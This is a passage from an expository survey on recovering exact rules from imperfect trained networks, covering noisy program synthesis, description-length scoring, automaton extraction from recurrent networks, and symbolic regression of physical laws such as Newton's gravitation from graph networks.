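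Handa and Rinard (2021) later proved in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* that, under two conditions, the chance of finding the exact program approaches certainty as examples accumulate. The inputs must eventually separate every pair of programs, and the noise must leave enough information to tell their outputs apart. More examples will not help if two programs differ only on an input that never comes up, or if one program puts "a" in front of a text, the other puts "b", and the noise always deletes the first character. A wrong error model can also prevent recovery. If the noise deletes characters, a measure of fit that allows for replaced characters but not for missing ones never leads to the right program.

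Si and Zhang compared random errors with deliberately chosen ones. In one of their examples, a program has to turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" into "Grace". If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", the rules "return the first word" and "return the second word" each fit one example. On eight hand-picked tasks, one well-chosen change led to a wrong program every time. Random typos did so in 10.3% of trials, and random changes of a similar size did so in 16.7%.

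A network's mistakes are usually systematic, even though nobody chooses them to mislead an investigator. Angluin and Laird's noise averages out because each new example has an independent chance of error. A trained network is a fixed function, so asking it about the number 50 repeatedly normally gives the same answer every time. The same weights also produce every answer, so a slightly misplaced boundary affects a whole group of neighbouring inputs. Mistakes are also more likely where the training examples gave little guidance, for instance on ties between two numbers or just beside a boundary.

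A network's errors often fall where the closest rivals differ from the target rule, as with the curved boundaries in Casper's number-pair puzzle, so its overall error rate can make recovery look easier than it is. An investigator should check how often the network is wrong on the inputs that separate the leading candidates.

Self-correction avoids this problem because the random *r* spreads the queries over all inputs, so clustered mistakes behave like random ones. But it only works for a rule whose value at one input follows from its values at others. In Casper's puzzle, the label of one pair reveals little about the label of another pair chosen at random.

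### Paying for exceptions

If a class of rules allows arbitrary exceptions, there is no gap between the target rule and its closest alternatives, but a simplicity prior can compensate for the missing gap. A *two-part code* is one way to apply such a prior. It describes a network's answers by stating a rule and then listing the inputs where the network departs from it. The investigator picks the rule that makes the whole description shortest and treats the listed exceptions as mistakes. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) applies this idea, the minimum description length principle, to logic programs, where overfitting often appears as extra clauses that cover only noisy examples.

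The number of bits needed to specify the exceptions depends on how many ways there are to choose them. Two numbers out of 100 can be any of 4,950 pairs, so specifying the pair takes about 12 bits. "Divisible by 7" therefore describes the network from the divisibility example in about 12 bits plus the length of the rule. "Reject every number" needs 14 exceptions, which take about 55 bits to specify, and listing every answer takes 100 bits. Moving the exceptions into the rule doesn't shorten the description, because the rule then has to include them.

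Each extra bit in a rule halves its starting probability, and the number of bits needed to describe the exceptions measures how badly the rule fits. The result depends somewhat on how one counts the bits. In *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025), rules chosen with a related score predicted new cases more accurately than those from an existing description-length method, though the two did about equally well on noisy data. Favouring short descriptions helps much less with inferring goals, because a short but wrong goal, paired with a wrong error model, can fit the behaviour just as well as the right one.

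The same accounting applies to Casper's number-pair puzzle. Neither Casper nor the solvers calculated these lengths, so the figures below are new calculations from their published results. Casper's labelling function fits into about 85 characters of Python, or 680 bits at eight bits per character.

| Description of the network's 12,769 answers | Rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| List every answer | none | 12,769 bits |
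| Two filters, which miss 8.5% of answers | about 450 stored numbers | about 5,360 bits |
| Casper's function, which misses 1.4% | about 680 bits | about 1,360 bits |

Casper's function needs about 2,040 bits in total. The two filters need more than twice as many for their exceptions, before counting the stored numbers. So despite the network's mistakes, anyone who had thought of the true rule, Casper's function, could have seen from the network's answers alone that it was far better than either filter.

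The table of row patterns from the later reanalysis is a much stronger rival. Stating a pattern and any cutoffs for each of the 113 rows takes roughly 900 bits. Casper's function describes the correct labels in only about 200 fewer bits, and the row table might even be the shorter description of the network. If the network's mistakes only shift cutoffs, a table with the shifted cutoffs needs no list of exceptions.

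A better error model can remove most of the disadvantage of Casper's function. Its mistakes lie next to its boundaries, so listing them as if they could be anywhere wastes bits. Using a few bits for each of the roughly 95 cutoffs to state how far it had moved brings the total down to around 1,000 bits. That is close enough to the row table's total that the choice of programming language could determine which is shorter. On a wider range of numbers the function would clearly be shorter, because the table needs a new entry for every row.

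### Nearby constants and the search for the form

Even when the form of the rule is known, its exact constants can be hard to determine. Changing the 200 in the first step of Casper's function to 201 alters only 6 of the 12,769 labels, all beside a curved boundary, where the network is least reliable. Each extra exception takes about 6 bits to encode, so if the network were wrong on four of the six, its answers would favour 201 by about 12 bits. Most people would probably still guess 200 because it is a round number, which is a kind of simplicity prior. The picture of correct labels that Casper had published does distinguish 200 from 201.

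The power of 1.5 in the third step has the opposite problem. Using 1.51 instead changes most of the remainders and so scrambles most of the horizontal bars. Anyone who found the correct value would know at once, but a search that reached 1.51 would get almost no sign that it was close. This makes the puzzle chiefly a search problem. A computer can check a proposed program against the grid in a fraction of a second, but there are far too many 85-character programs to try them all. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, although faster methods exist for some classes of rules.

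A good source of guesses can make such a search practical. Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, trained a network to propose sets of rules for small invented languages. A conventional program checked each proposal and kept the one that fitted the most examples. On a task with 14 example instructions, this method got 98.75% of the answers to new instructions right, compared with 37.5% when it used only the network's most likely proposal. They had trained the network on many randomly generated languages of the same general kind. An investigator searching for Casper's function this way would first need a generator of similar labelling functions, including ones that take a remainder of a fractional power.

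## Extracting logical rules and automata from trained networks

Casper's labelling function was hard to find because a search had to guess the whole program at once. Rule extraction tries to avoid this by building a rule from the network's internal states, its weights or its outputs on well-chosen inputs. Much of this research concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the network updates a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, its only record of what it has read.

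A *finite automaton* works in the same way but has a fixed number of separate states. For example, the automaton for parity correctly decides whether a string of 0s and 1s of any length contains an odd number of 1s. It has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". A 1 moves it to the other state, and a 0 leaves it where it is. On the string 1101 it goes to odd, even, even and odd, so it answers "odd".

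The usual way to extract an automaton dates from the early 1990s. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, followed it in these steps:

1. Run many strings through the trained network and save the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group hidden states that lie close together. Each group becomes a state of the automaton, which accepts or rejects as the network does there.
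3. For each group and each possible next symbol, count which groups the network moves to, and keep only the most frequent move.
4. Merge any states that would give the same answers whatever symbols came next. A standard algorithm does this without changing the automaton's behaviour.

If a parity network's hidden states formed five groups, three that behave like "even" and two like "odd", the last step would reduce them to the two-state automaton.

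The second step, grouping the network's hidden states, is delicate. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) found that their algorithm could extract different automata from the same network, all consistent with the training data, so someone has to choose between them. Their method divided the range of each number in the hidden state into equal intervals. With two intervals per number, a hidden state of 8 numbers gives 256 cells, but one of 50 numbers gives more than a quadrillion. Wang and colleagues instead used k-means clustering, which can handle large hidden states but requires the user to set the number of groups.

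### Why grouping can remove errors

Suppose a network stores parity as a single number, near 0 for even and near 1 for odd, and answers "odd" when the number is above 0.45. Its update is slightly flawed, so each symbol also pulls the number 1% of the way towards 0.5. After 15 symbols the number is still about 0.07 or 0.93, so the network makes no mistakes on strings of that length. After 230 symbols the number for an even string has risen above 0.45, so the network answers "odd" for every string of that length or longer.

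When an investigator runs strings of up to 15 symbols through this network, the hidden states form two tight groups. A 1 always moves the network from one group to the other, and a 0 keeps it in the same group. The extracted automaton is therefore correct for strings of any length, including those on which the network fails. Each of its steps starts from exactly "even" or exactly "odd", so the 1% error can't build up from one step to the next.

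Real networks do drift like this. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) attributed poor performance on long strings to unstable internal versions of the automaton's states. Das and Mozer had already built a remedy into training with their system DOLCE, which assumed that the network's state was one of a finite set of states, corrupted by noise from inaccurate weights, and tried to recover the original. This explicit error model relies on the assumption that the task needs a finite set of states.

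The same idea works on weights. A unit that adds up weighted conditions and fires above a threshold often computes something close to an *M-of-N rule*, which is true when at least M of N conditions hold. Suppose the target rule is "at least two of three", and a trained unit has weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 1.6 with a threshold of 3.6. The unit is wrong about one of the eight combinations, because the last two conditions together reach only 3.5. Replacing each weight with the average, about 1.87, brings every pair to 3.73 and restores the exact rule. But if the third condition counted for less in the target rule, averaging would introduce an error.

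Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed a rule-extraction method in the early 1990s that groups a network's similar weights and averages each group. On DNA-analysis problems, their extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks, so the clearest evidence that an extracted rule can be more accurate than its source network comes from automata.

Decision trees suit networks that do not read sequences. The investigator has the network label many inputs, then fits a tree of yes-or-no questions to the labels. The tree will reproduce the network's mistakes if it has room for the extra branches, so limiting its size acts as a simplicity prior. For the divisibility network, if divisibility by 7 is one of the allowed questions, a tree with only that question matches 98 of the 100 answers. Copying the mistakes on 91 and 50 would take two more questions.

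### Automata that were more accurate than their networks

Wang and colleagues tested extraction on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1980s. They trained networks on strings of 3 to 15 digits, then compared each network with its automaton on 100,000 random strings of 200 digits. The table gives some of their results for three grammars. Grammar 3 requires an even run of 0s after any odd run of 1s, grammar 4 forbids three 0s in a row, and grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. (The paper labels the figures as errors, but its discussion treats 1.0 as a perfect score.)

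| Grammar | Passes through the training data | Network, short strings | Network, 200 digits | Automaton, 200 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 4 | 10 | 98% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result for grammar 3 is the most relevant to recovering a target rule. After 10 passes the network still made mistakes on short strings and was nearly always wrong on long ones, but Wang and colleagues could already extract the correct automaton from it. For grammar 5, they could not extract a correct automaton until the network stopped making mistakes altogether. They think its hidden states had not yet separated into the right groups, in which case rounding could not separate them either.

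Whether the extraction succeeded also depended on the number of groups. For each grammar, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks and extracted an automaton from each one 13 times, using 3 to 15 groups. The share of correct automata averaged 75% and ranged from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1. Many of the failures came from using too few groups.

Another of their results is only weak evidence that a wrong automaton is a better guide to the target rule than its network. Wang and colleagues trained two small networks, with nine hidden units each, that were perfect on short strings for grammars 3 and 4. The automata they extracted were wrong, scoring only 93% and 98% on those strings. As the test strings grew to 200 digits, the networks made more mistakes and the automata made fewer. But long random strings almost never satisfy these rules. Only about one 200-digit string in 17 million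 avoids three 0s in a row, so an automaton that rejected everything would score close to 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the growing share of strings to reject may explain the pattern.

Several of the "correct" automata still differed slightly from the intended grammars. Training had included no strings of fewer than three digits, and these automata had extra states that made them reject such strings, although the grammars allow some of them. They still scored perfectly because the test strings were also at least three digits long.

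If an investigator knows a limit on the number of states, a finite test can establish exact recovery. Two automata with at most five states each either agree on every binary string or disagree on one of eight digits or fewer, and there are only 511 such strings, counting the empty one. The test requires the correct answers for those strings, so the network's answers would suffice only if all 511 were right.

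### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* builds an automaton without access to hidden states. It uses membership queries about single strings and equivalence queries about whole proposed automata. For parity, it would start with the empty string, which the network classifies as even. The network classifies "1" as odd, so "1" must lead to a second state. The strings "0" and "11" get the same answer as the empty string, and "10" gets the same answer as "1", so every move now leads to a known state. L* then submits the two-state automaton as an equivalence query. If the reply is a counterexample, L* uses it to find an ending that separates two strings it had treated as the same, and adds a state.

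An investigator can answer membership queries by running the network, but equivalence queries are harder. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) proves that for one class of recurrent networks that assign weights to strings, no algorithm can always decide whether a given network and a given weighted automaton are equivalent.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a practical substitute for the equivalence queries that L* requires. Alongside the automaton that L* proposes, their method keeps a second, rougher one made by grouping the network's hidden states. When the two automata disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is returned to L* as a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong,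 the method splits one of its groups and continues. Agreement between the automata does not guarantee that either matches the network, but every counterexample is a string that the L* automaton misclassifies relative to the network.

They recovered all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata and recovered the exact automaton from 36 of them, with a limit of 30 seconds per network. On the networks they used for comparison, Omlin and Giles's method of dividing the hidden state into intervals never produced a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds and often generated more than 60,000 states.

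The counterexamples also exposed errors that testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method soon found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues described such cases as "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

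When applied to this network, L* produced a 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to random guessing. The automaton was neither the target rule nor a usable description of the network. K-means did no better, producing an automaton that rejected every string. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent such complicated behaviour. A person would probably have done better, because a few accepted strings would have brought email addresses to mind.

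Something similar happened with a network trained on balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. No finite automaton can follow this rule, because nesting can go arbitrarily deep. Each automaton that L* proposed handled nesting up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, until the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. A reader could easily guess the full rule from this series of automata, even though L* cannot express it.

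### What noise does to L*

L* treats every answer as correct, so a single wrong one can make it add a state that should not exist. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, using a later version of the algorithm. They generated hundreds of random automata with roughly 20 to 60 states, corrupted their answers and learned new automata from the corrupted versions. One type of corruption randomly chose whether to flip the answer for each string, then kept that choice fixed. Another gave each letter a score, and the corrupted version also accepted any string whose scores added up to zero or less.

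| Type of error | Strings the noisy device got wrong | Strings the learned automaton got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 1% | 12.6% |
| Random flips | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| Random flips | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Counting pattern | 0.25% | 0.40% |
| Counting pattern | 0.025% | 0.035% |

When random errors were rare enough, the learned automaton was about 16 times closer to the original than the device it had learned from, but when they were common, it was much further away. With the counting pattern, the learned automaton was never closer on average, however rare the errors were, because the algorithm started to learn the pattern. Trained networks also tend to make systematic errors, so the last two rows are probably more relevant to them.

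Even the best of these results did not recover the original automaton exactly. The learned automata typically had about twice as many states as the originals. In favourable cases, Ye and colleagues could remove about a third of the states by choosing an earlier, smaller automaton with nearly the same outputs as the final one.

### Fidelity against accuracy

Rules extracted from a network can't both match it exactly and correct its mistakes. In the drifting parity example, the two-state automaton is 100% accurate on strings of 230 symbols or more, but its fidelity there is only about 50%, because the network outputs "odd" for all of them. In 2004 the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou named this conflict the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposed separating rule extraction *for* neural networks, which should aim at fidelity, from rule extraction *using* neural networks, which should aim at accuracy.

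*A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* warned that limiting the number of groups may reduce fidelity. That is a defect when the aim is to explain the network, but a coarse grouping may help recover the target rule by removing the drift.

Weiss and colleagues aimed to extract automata faithful to the network, but one of their successes depended on missing the network's errors. Their network for the sixth Tomita grammar scored 99.94% on its test strings, yet the method returned the exact grammar because the search for counterexamples happened to stop before it found a string the network misclassified. A perfect equivalence query would have found one and rejected the grammar, and L* would then have added states to reproduce the network's mistakes.

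An investigator who wants the target rule therefore needs a reason to stop at a particular automaton. A small automaton that agrees with the network on many queries, followed by a sudden growth in states, suggests a rule with exceptions, though those exceptions may be part of the target rule. An auditor who wants to know whether an email filter will accept "25.net" should continue the extraction, because the auditor is looking for mistakes.

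Forcada, Corbí-Bellot and colleagues (1999) pointed out that ordinary algorithms infer exact automata from examples much more efficiently than recurrent networks do. They proposed using networks instead to find a simpler rule that explains most of the examples. To do this, they gradually changed the training score so that the network could end up misclassifying some strings with high confidence. In effect, training determines which examples are treated as exceptions, which could help when some of the labels are wrong.

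### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold*, in the early 1990s, that extracted automata could be illusions. One problem was that nearby hidden states may drift apart. Kolen simulated a network with three state units from a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points no longer all gave the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range. In such a network, even a tiny group of hidden states eventually splits, so it can't be treated as a single state of an automaton.

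Kolen's other objection was that the complexity of the result depends on how someone observes the system. For example, an observer might regularly note whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the left or the right. The notes consist of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of almost the same length. The runs from wheels of many speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, though a context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, can describe it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a language that needs a still more powerful grammar. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias decides whether a system counts as a finite automaton.

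Kolen also conceded that the network's real dynamics may not matter to someone who uses the network only to design an automaton and then discards the network. Someone looking for the target rule is in much the same position. An automaton that describes the network inaccurately can still be the correct rule, but the investigator then needs evidence for it other than its fit to the network's internal workings.

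L* addresses the first objection more directly. Kolen insisted that two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all future inputs. L* applies a version of this test, since it separates two strings only when some continuation makes the network's answers differ. Each state in the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted therefore corresponds to an observed difference in the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues offered a weaker reply, training networks from random initial hidden states and finding that this hardly affected extraction when they used enough groups. Their experiment did not measure what happens to neighbouring states within one trained network, which was Kolen's concern.

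The second objection still applies to L*, because the investigator chooses finite automata as the hypothesis class. Evidence that training itself produces a finite set of states would count against this objection, and Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) found some in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. Their method starts with a tree that has a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings. It then merges two states if both accept or both reject and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction. With 300 sample strings, it recovered the first six Tomita grammars in every run and the seventh in three runs out of five.

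They then compared a network after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data for grammar 6. Its test accuracy was perfect both times, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer sample strings after 20 passes. For the first six grammars, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued. They suggest that growing weights may explain this by pushing the hidden numbers towards their extreme values, which makes the network behave more like an automaton. Extra training might make a rule easier to recover even after test scores have stopped improving. However, all their networks were already perfect, so they did not test this on networks that still made mistakes.

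Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network on the parity of every string of up to 10 digits and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a full tree with a separate state for each string, in effect memorising the answers. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton had become finite, the network's error fell sharply for all string lengths at once, and the network could handle strings of up to 10,000 digits. The automaton still had many redundant states, but the standard merging algorithm reduced it to the two states needed to compute parity.

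The explanation relies on continuity. If two hidden states should lead to the same outputs, moving them closer together can quickly reduce the error, because nearby states give similar outputs. If the outputs should differ, training to reduce the error keeps them apart. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. Merging happened only with enough training data and small enough initial weights. Without merging, the network fitted its training examples but did no better than chance on strings of 100 digits. So for this task the finite states were more than a product of the observer's method, but only in networks trained under these conditions.

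These results may not carry over to transformers, which do not pass a single hidden state from one symbol to the next. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, van Rossem and Saxe found that the attention patterns merged, but they found no clear merging in the hidden layer. MIPS, which turns networks into Python programs and builds state machines as an intermediate step, also works on recurrent networks.

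## Fitting equations to the parts of a trained network

Automata suit rules about strings of symbols, but many rules relate quantities, such as the force between two planets and the distance between them. An investigator can look for such a rule with *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits numerical data, such as measurements or the outputs of a trained network. Researchers have had the most success fitting formulas to one part of a network at a time.

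### How the search works

The search stores each formula as an *expression tree*. In the tree for 3*x* + *y*, the plus sign is at the top, with *y* on one branch and a multiplication sign on the other, and 3 and *x* hang below the multiplication sign. The tree has five nodes, so the formula has a length of five. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, describe how the program PySR evolves such trees:

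1. Start several separate populations of formulas.
2. Pick a few formulas from a population, usually two, and compare them on error and length. The better one usually wins.
3. Copy the winner and change the copy, for example by replacing an operator, adding or removing a node, or swapping a branch with another formula.
4. After many such contests, simplify the formulas (*x* + *x* + *x* becomes 3*x*) and adjust their constants.
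5. Now and then, move formulas between populations.

PySR keeps the best formula it finds at each length, so it returns a list in which longer formulas have smaller errors. It then chooses the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added node, compared with the next shorter formula on the list.

The table shows part of such a list from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues ran an older program, Eureqa, on part of a network trained on simulated particles, where the force between two particles weakens as 1/*r*. Here *r* is the distance between them, Δ*x* and Δ*y* are its horizontal and vertical components, and *m*₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force.

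| Formula | Length | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| −8.71Δ*x*/*r* | 6 | 68.3 |
| −34.8Δ*x*/*r*² | 8 | 31.2 |
| −15.6*m*₂Δ*x*/*r*² | 10 | 7.9 |
| (10.7Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 14 | 2.5 |
| (4.59*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² | 16 | 0.47 |
| (4.55*m*₂Δ*y* − 15.5*m*₂Δ*x*)/*r*² − 0.238 | 18 | 0.42 |

Increasing the formula's length from 14 to 16 nodes cuts the error by more than four fifths, while adding another two nodes cuts it by only a tenth. The scoring rule therefore selects the 16-node formula, which has the correct form: dividing Δ*x* by *r* gives a direction, and dividing by *r* again makes the force weaken as 1/*r*. The extra −0.238 in the last row fits an error in the network.

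### Why a network helps

Symbolic regression could work on the original data directly, but the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of variables. When Cranmer and colleagues gave Eureqa the raw data for a system of six particles, it returned a meaningless formula that fitted poorly. A network can split the search into smaller ones. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies one unknown function to each of 100 inputs, adds the results and applies a second unknown function to the total. If each function has a billion candidates, a direct search has to cover a billion billion combinations. If a network has a separate part for each function, the investigator can fit them one at a time and search only two billion candidates in all.

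An investigator can also take as many samples from a network as they want, without measurement noise. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten temperature readings from a simulated rod, penalising it for violating the heat equation. They then sampled the network at 5,000 points and recovered the formula sin(3.144*x*) · e^(−1.981*t*). The correct constants are π and about 1.974, and most people would recognise 3.144 as π. But the researchers had supplied all of the heat equation except one constant, so the search only had to find its solution. Samples without noise can still be wrong, because they include the network's systematic errors.

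The third advantage is that an investigator can test a network for symmetries. AI Feynman, a system that Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, trains a network on the data and then, for example, adds the same amount to two of its inputs. If the output barely changes, only the difference between the inputs matters, and the system can replace the two variables with their difference. Measurements rarely include pairs of points that differ in exactly the right way, but a network produces an output for any input. Similar tests can show that a rule is a sum or product of simpler rules, which the system can look for separately.

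### Forces inside a network trained on particles

Cranmer and colleagues used a *graph network*, whose structure resembles the way forces work. For each pair of particles, a *message function* turns their positions, masses and charges into a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages sent to each particle, and a second function turns the total into a predicted acceleration. The messages could be forces, but a message of 100 numbers could encode the same information in a tangled form.

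The researchers therefore compared four versions of the network. The standard version had messages of 100 numbers. The bottleneck version limited each message to one number per dimension of the simulated space, so two or three. The sparse version started with 100 numbers and used a penalty to push most of them towards zero. The fourth version treated each message as a noisy signal and penalised the amount of information it carried. The table covers four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The middle column gives the R² for predicting the messages from a combination of the true force's components.

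| Version | Match between messages and true forces (R²) | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| Sparse | 0.98 to 1.00 for six laws, near 0 for two | 6 of 8 |
| Noisy | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

Small messages turn into forces when the second function is linear and invertible. The function must be linear in the messages if the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles, because applying it to a sum of messages must then give the same result as applying it to each message and adding the results. If a message also has as many numbers as the force has components, the function can be inverted, so each message must be a linear combination of those components. The 4.59 and −15.5 in the formula above are the coefficients of one such combination.

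The network's prediction error was a poor guide to whether the law could be recovered. For the 1/*r* force in two dimensions, the standard network had an error of 0.077 and the sparse one 0.079, yet the law could be recovered only from the sparse one. It could also be recovered from the noisy version, whose error was 3.5, about 45 times the standard network's. Some of that error probably came from the noise in its messages. Still, a much less accurate network with a helpful structure was a better source for the law than a more accurate one without it.

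The recovered formula also lacks *m*₁, the mass of the particle that feels the force. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same omission. They explained that the message function can compute accelerations instead of forces without changing the network's predictions. The formula correctly describes how the particles move, but it is incomplete as a force law.

Cranmer and colleagues compared a formula with its network on new data, using simulated clumps of dark matter called halos. They withheld the densest 20% of halos and trained the network on the rest to predict how much denser than average each halo's surroundings were. They then extracted a formula from the network and refitted its constants to the same training data.

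| | Error on training halos | Error on withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training halos less well but was much more accurate on the unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows the exact law here, so the result shows better generalisation but can't show exact recovery. The same is true of *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, in which Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) trained a graph network on halos from one simulation program to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains. Formulas fitted to the network's parts were about as accurate as the network, including on halos from five other programs.

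### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

The clearest case of an exact law recovered from an imperfect network uses real astronomical data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) took NASA data on the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from 1980 to 2013 in half-hour steps. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years and checked it on the last three.

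The network was not given the masses, so each body had one adjustable number that played the role of its mass. The network divided the total force on a body by this number to get the body's acceleration. Training adjusted these numbers together with the weights of the learned force function. The trained network's accelerations had a relative squared error of around 0.2%, which corresponds to being off by 4% or 5%. Its predicted orbits were accurate at first but drifted away from the real ones after several months.

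Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 samples from the force function. PySR tested more than a hundred million formulas, and the highest-scoring was Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses and to the inverse square of the distance, and points along the line between the bodies. Even with the network's imperfect masses, this formula predicted the orbits better than the network did.

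The last step was to replace the learned force function with Newton's formula and fit the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses. Newton's formula probably helped because, unlike the learned function, it can't change shape slightly to compensate for a wrong mass.

The masses that remained hardest to estimate were those of bodies that barely affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moons. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so it has to be estimated from the planet's pull on other bodies. When that pull is weak, the mass is hard to estimate accurately even with the exact formula.

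### How much the researchers had supplied

Lemos and colleagues state that they could only recover the law because they had built in a good deal of physics:

- Newton's second law, because the network divides force by mass.
- Newton's third law, because the network computes one force for each pair of bodies and applies its negative to the other body.
- Spherical symmetry, which they encouraged by rotating the whole system at random during training.
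- Forces that act between pairs, add up, and depend on relative positions.
- Convenient variables, including spherical coordinates, logarithms of large quantities and, for the formula search, the distance between the bodies.

These assumptions leave much less to discover than "Newton's law from raw data" suggests. If a force depends only on two masses and the displacement between them, and no direction is special, it must point along the line between the bodies, so the only thing left to find is how its strength depends on the two masses and the distance.

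The search also allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A short formula built from these can contain *r*² or *r*³ but not *r* to the power 1.98, so the exponent came out as exactly 2 partly because of this restriction. ARC similarly recovered an exact rule by rounding a tiny network's weights to 1s and −1s. The search still had to use the data to pick *r*² over *r* and *r*³, and the product of the masses over every other combination, so this was a real discovery within a narrow range of options. Tan and colleagues mention that transformers trained on planetary motion predicted it accurately without recovering Newton's law, which also suggests that the built-in structure mattered.

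Real planets don't follow Newton's law exactly, either. General relativity is more accurate, and the difference is measurable in Mercury's orbit. If the network had learned a trace of that difference, a preference for short formulas would have removed it along with the network's mistakes. As with "went" and "goed", a simplicity prior can't distinguish a real exception from an error.

### Formulas that predicted better than their networks

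*SymTorch* is also the name of a software package that lets researchers replace any part of a network with a formula and continue training the rest. Tan and colleagues report recovering the interaction forces in all four of their particle systems, but they count a formula as correct if it has the right form. One formula they counted as correct has *r* + 0.036 where the law has *r*, and lacks a Δ*y* term. Someone who didn't already know the law would have to decide whether the 0.036 was an error or part of the rule.

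Another of their experiments shows that a formula can predict better than its network and still be wrong. It used the Lorenz system, three equations for a chaotic process in which small differences grow quickly. They mixed its three variables into ten and trained a network to compress them back to three and predict how they change. They then replaced the part that made predictions with formulas. On the later half of the trajectory used for training, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2 and the formulas 15.7. But averaged over 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas had a much lower error than the network. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had fitted the peculiarities of the one trajectory it was trained on.

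The formulas were not the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's arbitrary choice of coordinates, but that can't explain all of the difference. The Lorenz equations multiply at most two variables together, and no linear change of coordinates can alter that. Two of the three formulas contain products of three variables, so some of their terms must be errors.

The choice among candidate formulas matters as much as the search. Tan and colleagues also fitted formulas to the arithmetic of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. For adding, multiplying and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on PySR's list, but the scoring rule preferred a longer one. For multiplication it chose

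*x*₁(*x*₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin *x*₀)),

which is the correct product plus an odd correction. This is the conflict between fidelity and accuracy again. The correction may describe the model's mistakes, but anyone looking for the target rule should examine the shorter formulas on the list before accepting the top-scoring one. For the fourth task, counting the 1s in a string, the correct formula never appeared.

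A network can also be a poor source because its outputs are jagged. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026, first posted 2025) penalised networks during training for outputs that change sharply near the training points. Over 20 datasets, this raised the average R² of the extracted formulas by 0.053. The formulas' R² rose from 0.111 to 0.335 on data about football players, but only from 0.909 to 0.911 on data from a power plant. The penalty could also make the network itself less accurate. On Californian house prices, even a fairly light penalty lowered the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.63.

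Those scores measure how well a formula fits the data, so they are weak evidence of exact recovery. One of the datasets, Friedman #1, comes from a known formula, but its R² rose only from 0.567 to 0.593. The formula contains a sine, which the four permitted operations can't express exactly. Smoothing also assumes that the target rule is smooth. It would probably make a rule like Casper's harder to find, because taking a remainder produces sudden jumps.

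### When matching the output is not enough

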